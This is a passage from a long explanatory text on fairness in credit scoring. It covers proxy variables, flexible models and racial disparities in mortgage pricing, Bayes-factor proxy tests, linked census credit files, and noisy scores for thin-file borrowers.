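These definitions can classify a variable differently when it has some predictive value of its own. If South had just lost its main employer, its residents might default more often at every level of income. District would then keep some weight after the lender added income. It would no longer be a proxy under the Federal Reserve researchers' definition, but it could still be one under Prince and Schwarcz's if some of its predictive value came from group membership. How often a person has moved house may be a real example. Sandy and colleagues note that it may have predictive value without a clear business purpose, and may also indicate race or ethnicity.

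A set of variables can reveal a group even if none of them does so alone. Imagine a town where group A mostly owns houses and rents flats, while group B mostly rents houses and owns flats:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a house | 225 | 25 |
| Rents a house | 25 | 225 |
| Owns a flat | 25 | 225 |
| Rents a flat | 225 | 25 |

Owners, renters, people in houses and people in flats are each split evenly between the two groups. A reviewer who checked the two variables separately would therefore find no link to group, but together they predict a person's group correctly nine times in ten. A scorecard that adds points for owning to points for living in a house cannot pick out the combinations that reveal group, but more flexible models can. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, call a single variable that reveals group a simple proxy, and a set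 of variables that does so together a complex proxy.

They also separate proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recreate the characteristic from the inputs, from proxy use, which is what the model does with those inputs. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) shows why this distinction matters. The researchers built twelve models to predict default from public records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. All twelve came close to treating men and women equally on standard measures, with an adverse impact ratio as high as 0.99. The researchers then trained more models to predict each customer's gender from the other variables. The best reached an AUC of 0.65. Age and marital status helped most, but credit limits and recent bills also helped.

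Navya and colleagues conclude that a model can pass the usual audits and still discriminate. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the inputs contained some information about customers' gender. The inputs predicted gender with an AUC of 0.65, which is only modestly better than guessing. This does not show that the default models used that information, or that women lost credit because of it.

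### Do better models recover race?

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, measured how much a flexible model gains from inferring a borrower's race from other variables. They studied US mortgages, for which lenders must report the applicant's race, and linked those reports to records of loan outcomes. The data covered 9.4 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. A loan counted as a default if it fell 90 or more days behind within three years. The loan count and dates, and the detailed figures below, come from a 2020 presentation by Fuster and colleagues.

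The researchers compared two ways of predicting default from the same information, which included income, FICO score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the type of loan, but not the borrower's race. The older method, logistic regression, cut the main variables into bands and gave each band a weight, much as in Dana's scorecard. The newer method, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree divides borrowers by one variable and then divides each group by another, so a low credit score can matter more for some borrowers than for others without anyone specifying the combination.

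Both methods predict about the same total number of defaults, so if switching to the new one makes some borrowers look safer, it must make others look riskier. In the district example, moving from district to income lowers the risk rating of every high earner and raises that of every low earner, which helps 75 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B. The mortgage results showed a smaller difference in the same direction. In a VoxEU column about a 2018 draft, the researchers reported that the random forest lowered the predicted risk of about 65 per cent of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers and about 50 per cent of black and Hispanic borrowers.

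The researchers considered two explanations, which they wrote as simple formulas. In both, y is the outcome, x stands for the permitted variables and ε for chance:

flexibility: y = P(x) + ε
triangulation: y = βx + γg + ε

In the flexibility case, race doesn't help predict default once the lender knows borrowers' other characteristics, such as income, debt and credit score, but the link between those characteristics and default is too complicated for the older method. The random forest captures it better, and one group loses because more of its members have combinations of characteristics that do carry a higher risk of default. In the triangulation case, the link is a straight line, but race also predicts default. The forest then improves its predictions by using the other characteristics to predict each borrower's race.

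For example, suppose group B has many very high and very low incomes, group A clusters in the middle, and group B defaults more often at every income. If average incomes are equal, a straight line fitted to income cannot reflect the difference in default rates between the groups, but a curve can, by raising the predicted risk at both ends. Group B's richest members would then receive a higher predicted risk because of their group's default rate.

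Fuster and colleagues first tested how well the inputs predicted race. A random forest trained to identify black and Hispanic borrowers reached an AUC of 0.753, so the inputs contained a good deal of racial information. Logistic regression did almost as well, at 0.748, though the forest explained more of the variation (8.1 per cent against 6.1 per cent).

They then asked how much of the improvement in predicting default came from race. Their test was to show race openly to both methods and compare the AUCs:

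| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, in bands | 0.8569 | 0.8573 |
| Random forest | 0.8634 | 0.8641 |

Adding each borrower's race to the older model raised its AUC by 0.0004. Switching to the forest, without including race, raised the AUC by 0.0065, about sixteen times as much. This suggests that the forest's advantage did not come mainly from other variables acting as a proxy for race. If it had, adding race to the older model should have produced most of the same gain.

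The split depends on the measure of accuracy and on whether race or the new method is added first. Across the versions in the presentation, the new method accounted for between 69 and 98 per cent of the improvement. The lowest figure came from a version that let race change the effect of the other variables, with accuracy measured as the share of predicted defaults that were real. Race accounted for the remaining 31 per cent in that case, so triangulation was not always negligible. The researchers still had good reason to conclude that flexibility mattered more.

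But this split concerns accuracy across all borrowers, not the gap between groups. A model could noticeably change a minority's ratings and gain little in overall accuracy, because most borrowers would be unaffected. "Flexibility" also doesn't rule out a role for past discrimination. The VoxEU column says historic injustice may be one reason some groups more often have the combinations of characteristics that predict default.

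### From predicted risk to interest rates

To see what the new ratings would do to borrowers, Fuster and colleagues imagined competing lenders that charge just enough to break even:

(1 − P) × (1 + R) × L + P × S = (1 + ρ) × L

Here L is the loan, R the interest rate, P the chance of default, S what the lender recovers after a default, and ρ the lender's cost of funds. A higher rate makes default more likely, so for some borrowers no rate lets the lender break even, and it refuses them.

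| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, black borrowers | 77.7 per cent | 79.3 per cent |
| Accepted, white non-Hispanic borrowers | 90.3 per cent | 91.1 per cent |
| Rate relative to market average, black borrowers | +0.022 points | +0.060 points |
| Rate relative to market average, white non-Hispanic borrowers | −0.083 points | −0.090 points |

The random forest accepted more black borrowers and slightly narrowed the gap in acceptance, but it widened the gap in interest rates from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a $200,000 mortgage, that increase amounts to about $90 in interest in the first year.

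Some of this comes from the change in who gets a loan, because the borrowers whom only the forest accepts are risky and pay high rates. Among people whom both methods accept, the average rate rose by about 0.01 points for black and Hispanic borrowers and fell by about 0.02 points for white and Asian borrowers. Rates also became more spread out within groups, most of all among black borrowers, so some people gained or lost much more than the average for their group.

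### Other data, other comparisons

Later research on credit files is more hopeful. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity*, compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model of default. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because it handled poor-quality data better, and it raised those borrowers' standing. This does not refute Fuster and colleagues, who gave the same variables to an old method and a new one. Albanesi and Vamossy started from a commercial score that misclassified many people, particularly those with low scores, so a better model had more errors to correct.

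In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that a different model made default predictions more accurate for both minority and non-minority borrowers but only slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between them. They measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of default and the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Predictions from a commercial score, VantageScore 3.0, had an error of 0.092 for non-minority borrowers and 0.146 for minority borrowers. XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, cut these to 0.077 and 0.124, leaving 87 per cent of the original gap.

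This kind of error can be larger for one group without the model being worse for that group, because the measure tends to rise with the default rate, up to a rate of 50 per cent. In the district example, a lender that knew only each group's default rate would have an error of 0.128 for group A and 0.188 for group B, even though its ratings would be perfectly calibrated for both. Some of the gap that Blattner and Nelson found may therefore reflect how often each group defaults rather than how well the model predicts which members will default.

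Flexible models may also outperform the people they replace and still be biased. In *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, Fu, Huang and Singh (2020) used loan listings from Prosper.com, where individual investors chose whom to fund. Their model predicted default better than the investors did and directed more funding to borrowers with few alternatives. They also found suggestive evidence that the model was biased by race and gender, although it received neither as an input. After they corrected for this bias, the model was less accurate but still chose better investments than the investors did.

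### A European lender and the price of a correction

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (preprint, July 2026) reports much larger disparities than the mortgage research. It covers 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2 per cent of borrowers defaulted within a year. The 38 predictors included ordinary financial records, use of the lender's mobile app and answers to psychological tests.

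| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression after reweighing | 0.723 | 0.85 |

According to the preprint, none of the models received the applicant's group, so the low ratios came from other variables that acted as proxies for it. Reweighing the training data raised the ratio above four-fifths and lowered AUC by 0.011.

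Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts when the builder fits the model. The weights make default equally common in every group, so inferring which group a borrower belongs to improves the model's predictions less. In the district example, the builder would count each defaulter in group B as 0.8 of a person and each defaulter in group A as 1.33, with smaller adjustments for repayers. Both groups would then appear to default at 20 per cent. Reweighing also makes predictions less accurate when a variable does predict default. A model that used only income would put high earners' risk of default at 12 per cent instead of the correct 10, and low earners' at 28 instead of 30. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* argues more generally that machine learning combined with explicit fairness goals may help reduce disparities in access to credit.

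The preprint is weak support for that case, because its figures contradict one another. It reports a large weight for the group indicator in the logistic regression (+0.36), even though it states that group was not an input. The model's mean squared error is 0.162, higher than the 0.129 that would result from giving every applicant the same 15.2 per cent risk of default. The reported approval rates for the two groups have a ratio of 0.67 and a gap of 5.7 percentage points, which is possible only if the model approved about 12 per cent of one group and 17 per cent of the other. Since nearly 85 per cent of borrowers repaid, such a model could have classified at most about a third of applicants correctly, but the preprint reports an accuracy of 78.5 per cent.

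Even without these contradictions, the results would come from a single lender whose data nobody else can examine. The groups are also guesses based on surnames and postcode clusters. The ratios of 0.67, 0.58 and 0.85 are best treated as unconfirmed.

### Sharma's test for a revealing variable

Many lenders use both judgement and correlations to decide which variables reveal too much about an excluded characteristic. Correlation describes a whole population on average, so it can miss a variable that reveals nothing about most people but a great deal about a few. Sharma's test is designed to find the most revealing part of a variable instead. Sharma works for Upstart, a US lending marketplace that paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

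The test takes one variable and one group at a time. The lender divides the variable into regions, such as occupational categories or ten equal slices of income, and calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the group. If the highest share reaches a threshold, the variable counts as a proxy. The regions must not be too small, since a region containing one person always belongs entirely to one group or another. Sharma recommends allowing for chance by using the low end of the range of plausible shares.

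The threshold is harder to choose. A rule that flagged any region where at least 95 per cent of people belonged to the group would rarely protect a small group, even though it applied the same standard to every group. Suppose 38 per cent of a group's members hold an account at a certain credit union, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. If the group is half of a population of 10,000, the credit union has 1,900 customers from the group and 100 others, so the group's share is exactly 95 per cent and the rule flags the credit union. If the group is 3 per cent of the population, the same rates give 114 customers from the group and 194 others, so the group's share is only 37 per cent and the rule does not flag it.

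In both cases, members are 19 times as likely as non-members to use the credit union. This number is the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence points to one possibility over another. It connects the odds before and after seeing the evidence:

odds of membership within the region = Bayes factor × odds of membership in the population

A share of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. If a group makes up half the population, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so reaching 19 to 1 requires evidence with a Bayes factor of 19. If the group makes up 3 per cent, the starting odds are 3 to 97, and the Bayes factor must be 19 × 97/3, or about 614.

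Sharma therefore keeps the Bayes factor the same for every group and lets the threshold vary. With B for the chosen Bayes factor and π for the group's share of the population, the threshold is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

| Group's share of population | Bayes factor needed under a fixed 95 per cent rule | Threshold if the Bayes factor is always 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 4.75 | 98.7 per cent |
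| 50 per cent | 19 | 95 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 614 | 37 per cent |

Sharma's test found proxies in artificial data that averages missed. In one case, the group made up 20 per cent of the population but 91 per cent of the people within a narrow range of the variable, even though the correlation between the variable and group membership was only 0.02. In public US census records, a standard average measure linked Asian and Pacific Islander people more strongly to birth in the United States than to birth in China, India or Vietnam, while Sharma's test picked out those three countries.

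Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged variable instead of deleting it, using a correction calculated from the person's other records. In Californian census data, having no high-school diploma was a proxy for one racial category at a Bayes factor of 3. Deleting education from a model of who earned over $50,000 lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting education with a neural network brought the revealing share below the threshold and kept between 51 and 89 per cent of what education had added to the AUC, depending on the strength of the correction. Sharma did not try the method on loans.

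In the district example, the lender still has to judge how large a Bayes factor should count against a variable. The groups are equal in size and the most revealing district is 80 per cent one group, so district has a factor of 4. Income has a factor of 3. A lender that required a factor of 19 would clear both variables, even though district only stands in for group membership. Lowering the requirement to 3 would flag both, including income, which does predict default. The test measures only how much a variable reveals about group membership, and district and income are nearly alike in that respect.

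Sharma lets the lender choose the Bayes factor. One suggestion is to base it on variables that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which differ clearly between groups. This is practical, but what counts as a proxy would then depend on current practice, and a lender with a commercial interest in keeping a variable would choose the standard.

The test also misses variables that reveal a person's group only in combination. In the town of houses and flats, owning, renting, living in a house and living in a flat each have a Bayes factor of 1, so tenure and housing type would both pass, although together they reveal nearly everyone's group. Sharma acknowledges this and relies on tests for disparate impact to catch what remains. Weerts and colleagues are also cautious about their legal framework, which they did not design to clear a model of direct discrimination, roughly what US law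 calls disparate treatment.

### The lender's own model

Researchers know everything about a model they rebuild, but no lender used that model. Fuster and colleagues compared two methods they had fitted themselves, for hypothetical lenders that set rates by a break-even formula. Actual lenders may have other data, add rules, set different cut-offs and let staff make exceptions. Researchers studying a rebuilt model could therefore miss a proxy in a lender's formula, or find one that the lender removed years ago.

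Like the data behind the early scorecards, the mortgage data cover only loans that a lender had approved. Real lenders had approved even the roughly one in five black borrowers whom the simulated lenders would have refused. If lenders had held one group to a stricter standard, the members they approved would be unusually safe borrowers, and a model fitted to their loans could underestimate the risk of other applicants from that group.

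Rebuilt models are therefore good at showing what can happen when a lender applies a certain method to certain data, and how changing either one affects the result. Establishing what a particular lender did to its applicants requires access to the lender's own files, which investigators in Massachusetts had in the case of the student lender Earnest.

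## Credit files linked to census records: what past disadvantage does to a score

A rebuilt model can show how a hypothetical lender would rate borrowers, but not how the scores in everyday use affect a whole population. Measuring that requires people's race, income and family background, which credit files leave out. Researchers have often guessed race from ZIP codes instead, or studied mortgages, because US lenders must report mortgage applicants' race. But mortgage applicants have better scores than most people, and studies of them typically find that white borrowers score 10 to 60 points higher than black borrowers. The gap is about 100 points among all adults with a score.

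Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, arrived at that figure by linking the credit files of more than 25 million people to census forms and federal tax returns. The larger of their two samples covers people born between 1978 and 1985, whom they linked to their parents through the tax returns that claimed them as children. The smaller is a 1 per cent sample of people of all ages. Race comes from people's own answers on census forms. The credit files run from 2004 to 2020 at four-year intervals, and each includes a VantageScore 4.0, which uses the same 300 to 850 scale as most FICO scores. The samples leave out people without a Social Security number and people the census missed. The Census Bureau also matches only 80 per cent of Hispanic people to other records, compared with 92 per cent of white people.

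### Where the gap comes from

| | Average score, 2020 | Seriously late in the past four years, at age 30 | Seriously late within four years, after a score of 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 719 | 36 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Black | 621 | 73 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Asian | 746 | 20 per cent | 39 per cent |

"Seriously late" means 90 or more days behind on at least one account or bill. The last column covers people aged 35 to 42.

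The gap in credit scores between white and black people is already 95 points at age 25 and is still 92 at age 60. Family income matters about as much as race. People whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes average 630 in their late thirties, compared with 740 for those from the top fifth. But family income does not account for the racial gap, since black people from families at the 90th percentile of income score about the same as white people from families at the 25th. Men and women have nearly identical scores.

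At age 30, 94 per cent of black people have a credit file, slightly more than in the population as a whole, and they average 10 accounts compared with 11 for white people. To see which entries in the files produce the gap in scores between the two groups, Bakker and colleagues gave more weight to black people whose files resembled those of white people, until the groups matched on a given characteristic, and then measured how much of the gap was left. Matching on "authorised user" accounts, through which parents can add a child to their own credit card, removed 12 per cent of it. Matching on the age and type of the first account removed another 1 per cent, and matching on late payments and other delinquencies a further 65 per cent. The small share for the first account is the more useful result, since a large share for late payments is to be expected when scores are calculated mainly from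 payment history.

Few of these early delinquencies are on mortgages or car loans. Among black 30-year-olds, more than 36 per cent have a non-medical bill in collection, usually for a phone, television, electricity or gas, and 24 per cent have a medical bill in collection. The average sum owed on the utility bills is $984. Fifteen per cent are seriously late on a credit card and 14 per cent on a student loan. VantageScore 4.0 no longer counts medical bills but does count the other debts.

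### Two biases in opposite directions

At a score of 650, 61 per cent of black borrowers fell seriously behind over the next four years, compared with 47 per cent of white borrowers. The score therefore fails the calibration test and understates black borrowers' risk relative to that of white borrowers. The same happens with family background. At 650, 54 per cent of people from the poorest fifth of families fell behind, compared with 43 per cent of those from the richest fifth.

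The pattern appears in more than one score. Bakker and colleagues found a similar pattern when they built their own prediction from the same files. The Federal Reserve had also found it when it linked credit files to Social Security records for its 2007 report to Congress. VantageScore found no such bias in its own analysis, but it inferred race from ZIP codes.

The score also fails the balance test, which compares people who went on to behave in the same way, and on this test it works against black borrowers. An earlier version of the study, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025), reports that among people who had no serious delinquency in the four years after they were scored, black people scored about 70 points lower than white people. Some of them may have had older problems on file, so the researchers also looked at people with no late payment at any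 time between 1997 and 2020. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that among 25-year-olds in this group, black consumers scored more than 30 points lower than white consumers, and Hispanic consumers 13 points lower. By age 35, the difference between black and white consumers had narrowed to 15 points (773 against 788).

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score cannot pass both tests when groups default at different rates. VantageScore passes neither, and it errs in opposite directions. An invented example with two scores and two groups of 1,000 people shows how that can happen:

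| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 650 | 300 | 700 |
| – will default | 120 (40 per cent) | 350 (50 per cent) |
| Score of 750 | 700 | 300 |
| – will default | 70 (10 per cent) | 60 (20 per cent) |
| Average score of repayers | 728 | 691 |

At either score, members of group B default more often than members of group A, so the score underestimates their risk on average. But group B has far more people at 650, and half of those people will repay. They make up 350 of the group's 590 repayers, compared with 180 of 810 in group A, so the average score of group B's repayers is 37 points lower than that of group A's. Group B's repayers get lower scores because of the members who default, even though the group's scores are still too high for its default rate.

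Correcting one fault makes the other worse. If the lender took 30 points off everyone in group B, a score would come closer to meaning the same thing in both groups, but group B's repayers would be 67 points behind the other group's. Bakker and colleagues estimate that black people would be about 130 points behind white people, instead of 100, if the score captured everything race predicts about delinquency.

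Someone who has never paid late can still lose points. Dana lost 35 points for using more than half of her card limit and 30 for the age of her oldest account. Black and Hispanic people are half as likely as white people to have an authorised-user account, which can give a young adult the benefit of a parent's long, clean credit history.

A lender cannot act on the balance result directly, since nobody knows when borrowers are 25 whose record will still be spotless years later. The result matters because people with lower scores who do keep a spotless record still face the prices and limits that go with those scores in the meantime.

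### What income, wealth and childhood place explain

The obvious explanation for missed payments is a lack of money. Bakker and colleagues tested it on people in their twenties, for whom the black-white gap in serious delinquency between 2004 and 2008 was 37 percentage points. They ranked everyone by household income from 0 to 100 and found that each step up the ranking went with a 0.35-point lower chance of delinquency. Black people were about 16 steps lower on average. Income therefore accounts for

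0.35 × 16 ≈ 5.5 points

or 15 per cent of the gap. Allowing for ups and downs in income, by giving each of 100,000 possible five-year income paths its own effect, raised this to 19 per cent. Adding savings and net wealth, for the 7,200 people who had also taken part in a government survey of household finances, raised it to 33 per cent. The researchers regard such figures as upper limits, on the assumption that whatever else helps people repay also tends to go with higher income.

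They also stress that the gap was still 37 points among people whose households earned over $300,000 in each of the five years, though that group has only 4,100 members. Among the 232,000 people with household incomes consistently over $100,000, the gap was 22 points, so being well off seems to narrow it but not close it.

Tax returns show what people earn but not who else depends on that income, so the researchers surveyed 702 black and white adults aged 22 to 30. Black respondents were 11 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment in the past year than white respondents with similar education, parents' education and home counties. The difference fell to 8 points after the researchers allowed for how much money people gave to friends and relatives and how much they could borrow from them, and to 2 points once they also allowed for how often people were asked for help. Unpredictable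 requests may make it hard to keep up with bills, or people who get frequent requests may tend to come from families and social circles where everybody is short of money. The survey cannot separate these two explanations.

Parents' credit scores predict delinquency better than income does, and statistically account for 37 per cent of the black-white gap. This led the researchers to look at childhood. They took 5.2 million people whose parents had moved to a different county exactly once, and compared those who were young at the time of the move with those who were older. Simply comparing people from different counties would also have picked up differences between the families who live there.

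Suppose 60 per cent of young adults from one county fall seriously behind on debt payments, and 40 per cent from another. On the study's estimates, a child who moved from the first county to the second at birth would be about 10 percentage points less likely to fall behind, and a child who moved at age 10 about 6 points less likely. Each extra year in a county had roughly the same effect until the early twenties, and moves after about 25 made no difference. By this measure, growing up in a place accounts for about 52 per cent of the difference in repayment between home counties.

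Two checks suggest that the effect is not explained by differences between families who move while their children are small and those who move later. Among families that moved before the child was born, how long before the birth they moved made no difference. When the researchers compared siblings who made the same move at different ages, the estimate was almost unchanged, at 50 per cent. Higher adult income accounted for only about a tenth of the effect.

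The 52 per cent applies to differences between counties, not between races. The evidence on race is more tentative. Children who moved came to resemble people of their own race in the new county much more than people of the other race, which suggests that black and white children in the same county can grow up in quite different financial surroundings. The method also does not identify which features of a place matter, since a family that moves changes schools, neighbours, employers and banks at once. Children from places where many people fall behind on car loans became more likely to fall behind on car loans in particular, which the researchers treat as suggestive evidence that children pick up local habits. They add that such habits may stem from what happened at institutions long ago, such as the collapse of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which held the deposits of formerly enslaved people.

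### How noise harms good borrowers

A score can also be less accurate for one group than for another, whatever the groups' average scores are. Blattner and Nelson measured this with the credit files of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property deeds and a marketing database rather than to census records. They estimated race from names and addresses. Among mortgage applicants, VantageScore 3.0's AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes.

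About half of the difference came from the kinds of credit files people had. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. A past serious default also made later defaults harder to predict, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have one. The rest of the difference was concentrated among people with clean files, whose first default is hard to predict. One possible reason is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings.

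Blattner and Nelson also estimated the noise directly, using a model in which a score equals the applicant's true creditworthiness plus a random error. The standard deviation of the error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. A sensible lender trusts a noisy score less and leans more on what it knows about similar applicants:

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average

w = (spread of true scores)² / [(spread of true scores)² + (noise)²]

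Suppose applicants with thick credit files and applicants with thin ones are equally creditworthy. In both groups, true scores average 640 with a standard deviation of 60, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated score reaches 680. The noise in the estimates is 30 points for thick files and 2.2 times that, 66 points, for thin ones.

| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the applicant's own score (w) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
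| Own score needed for approval | 690 | 728 |
| Chance of approval with a true score of 720 | 84 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Share of the group approved | 23 per cent | 16 per cent |

An applicant whose true score is 720 is well above the lender's standard. With a thick file she will probably get the loan, and with a thin one she probably won't, even though the lender has nothing against her and has made the best use of its information. Thin files can also help a group. If the cut-off were 600, below the average, the lender would approve 84 per cent of the thin-file group and 77 per cent of the thick-file group, because it would have trouble recognising the bad risks among thin files. Noise hurts a group when most of its members fall below the cut-off, because the lender then needs evidence that an applicant is an exception.

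In a simulation of the US mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson found that making scores equally precise for everyone would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been refused even though it made sense to lend to them. The simulation holds interest rates and the groups' underlying default risk fixed. It also assumes that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is, either directly or from the applicant's group. In practice, lenders can see that a file is thin but are not allowed to take race into account. The estimate shows how much noise may matter, but not where the missing information would come from.

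Noise may also explain some of the miscalibration. In the example, among people with an observed score of 720, true scores average 704 for those with thick files and 676 for those with thin files. The same observed score therefore means more risk in the thin-file group, even though nothing has biased the scores. This difference grows as observed scores rise further above the average. Bakker and colleagues note in their 2025 version that the miscalibration is larger at high scores than at low ones, which is consistent with noise being part of the cause.

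The two teams appear to disagree about calibration. According to Bakker and colleagues, a 2024 version of *How Costly is Noise?* found no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. The 2021 version shows different default rates between groups at the same score, but Blattner and Nelson warn there against calling this bias, because noise alone produced the same pattern in their simulations when the groups' true risks differed. Both teams could be right about the people they studied. Mortgage lenders look at income, savings and home value as well as the score, so the applicants they approve at 650 may be similar risks even if people with a score of 650 are not similar in general.

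### Would a better model help?

Blattner and Nelson narrowed the accuracy gap only a little with XGBoost, even with 219 variables. That would make sense if the problem lies in the credit files, because a more sophisticated formula should then do little to fix it. They also fitted separate models for minority and other applicants and gave minority applicants more weight in the data, but neither step made a noticeable difference. The variables that predicted default were much the same in each group, so taking an applicant's group into account could do little to improve the predictions.

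Albanesi and Vamossy came to the opposite conclusion. They used the files of a million households from another credit bureau, Experian, and combined a neural network with boosted decision trees. To imitate real use, they tested each model on data from two years after the data they had fitted it to. AUC rose for everyone, but most for the groups that had started lowest:

| AUC | Commercial score | Machine-learning model |
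|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of incomes | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Other incomes | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Mostly black or Hispanic ZIP codes | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other ZIP codes | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The gap between income groups shrank from 0.132 to 0.053, and the gap between ZIP codes from 0.062 to 0.029. The commercial score was much less accurate for people with thin files, past delinquencies or no mortgage, while the new model was nearly as accurate for them as for anyone else. The new model gave less weight than the commercial score to the length of a person's credit history and to recent credit applications, and more to the amounts owed.

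The two teams disagree partly because they studied different people. Blattner and Nelson looked only at mortgage applicants, who tend to have fuller files, while Albanesi and Vamossy included almost everyone with a credit record. Albanesi and Vamossy's comparison also somewhat favoured their new model, because they trained it on exactly the outcome they tested, serious delinquency excluding debts in collection. Builders of commercial scores commonly count such debts as defaults. Even so, it is hard to see why Albanesi and Vamossy got so much more out of their data than Blattner and Nelson, whose own models ranked people only about as well as the commercial score.

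A better model would probably help borrowers with low incomes or short credit histories, but it is unclear whether it would help black and Hispanic borrowers as a group. Albanesi and Vamossy had no record of race for most people, so they counted everyone in a ZIP code that was more than half black or Hispanic as a minority borrower. By that definition, minority borrowers rose about one percentile relative to others in the new ranking. In a smaller sample of people with mortgages, where lenders had recorded race, black and Hispanic borrowers fell about one percentile, or 5 points. Low-income and young borrowers gained in both samples.

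### How history gets into the file

Like the early scorecards, today's models reflect past lending decisions, because lenders do not learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Statisticians call attempts to estimate this "reject inference".

Over 90 per cent of the mortgage applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data, including those who had been refused, had some other loan. The researchers therefore checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. Among approved applicants, falling behind on these loans was a good guide to who would default on the mortgage. This measure is less useful for people whom every lender has turned away.

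Their other approach relied on the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which regulators examine whether banks meet the credit needs of their whole community. Banks lend more just before an examination. The extra borrowers are people a bank would ordinarily have refused, so their repayment indicates how risky borderline applicants are. If they default hardly more often than other borrowers, the bank cannot be distinguishing good risks from bad ones very well.

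Refusal also affects the applicant's own file. She cannot show that she would have repaid the loan, so her file stays thin, her score stays noisy, and the next lender has as little information as the last. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", borrowing a term economists use for unemployment that persists long after its cause has ended.

It is less clear how much of the racial gap this loop explains. Black and white people have almost the same number of accounts at 30, and the type and timing of the first account explain almost none of the gap. The loop probably does more to make scores inaccurate than to lower the average. But people with the same number of accounts can have different kinds. In the 2025 version, Bakker and colleagues report that among people with an account by age 20, 56 per cent of black people had started with a student loan, compared with 33 per cent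 of white people. The federal government offers most student loans on standard terms, whatever the borrower's credit score, so having one is little evidence of whether a private lender would accept the borrower.

Credit limits create a similar loop. Black and white people owe about the same amount on credit cards, but black people have much lower limits and so use a larger share of them, even when their incomes and past repayment are similar. If Dana's card had twice the limit, her score would be 35 points higher with the same debt and habits.

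A low score may help cause the missed payments it predicts. Bakker and colleagues calculate that a typical borrower with a score just below "prime" pays $28 more a month on a five-year, $20,000 car loan than a typical prime borrower. For someone barely covering their bills, that could be enough to cause a late payment. They have not tried to measure this effect, but the possibility complicates both of their tests, which treat repayment as a fact about the borrower.

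Everyday bills mostly enter a credit file when they go unpaid. If Dana pays her phone bill on time for five years, her file doesn't improve. If she moves house, overlooks a final bill of $90 and the company sends it to a collection agency, the entry can stay on her file for seven years. Rent usually works the same way. The rule is the same for everyone, but it does the most harm to people who have few loans to offset such an entry. Someone with a mortgage and two car loans adds payments to their file every month, while someone who rents and takes the bus may pay just as regularly but have few of those payments recorded.

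Bakker and colleagues conclude that delinquencies, rather than the scoring formula, are the underlying cause of the gaps in access to credit, and that changing the formula would do little to close them. They also doubt that discrimination by lenders explains most of the delinquencies, because phone and utility companies offer standard terms to all their customers. This argument is persuasive about the lenders and bills of the past twenty years, but it does not rule out earlier discrimination as a cause. If a bank refused a man a mortgage in 1965 because of where he lived, his granddaughter may have less wealth, have more relatives who need help and have gone to a worse school. In the linked data, all of this would appear as her home county, her parents' credit scores and her own late payments.

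The data also can't show which gaps are unjust. Suppose a woman of 24 misses a phone bill because she has sent the money to her mother. Her missed payment predicts further ones, and a lender that ignored it would probably lose money. Whether she should pay more for a car loan at 30 because of it depends on who ought to bear the cost of her family's poverty.

The files also lack information from lenders. Bakker and colleagues could not see anyone's loan terms. Blattner and Nelson treated an application as refused if no new mortgage appeared within nine months, so they would have counted people who changed their minds. Neither team could observe what a lender knew when it made a decision, what it earned from the loan, or why it chose to predict one outcome rather than another.

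## Audits with a decision-maker's own data: profits, costs and the choice of target

A lender has records of what it knew about each applicant, what it charged and what it earned. Outsiders rarely see such records, but a few lenders, a hospital and a city government have let researchers use theirs. With this access, auditors can compare decisions with their outcomes. One audit found that an online lender made less money on black borrowers than on others, which suggests that it charged them too little for their risk. Another found that a hospital score predicted costs accurately but still missed many of the sickest black patients, because cost was a poor measure of illness.

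### Becker's outcome test

One way to look for discrimination is to compare how often a lender approves people from different groups who have similar records. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, call this a benchmark test. It is reliable only if the researcher knows everything the lender knew. If a loan officer looked at payslips that the researcher never saw, a difference in income can look like prejudice.

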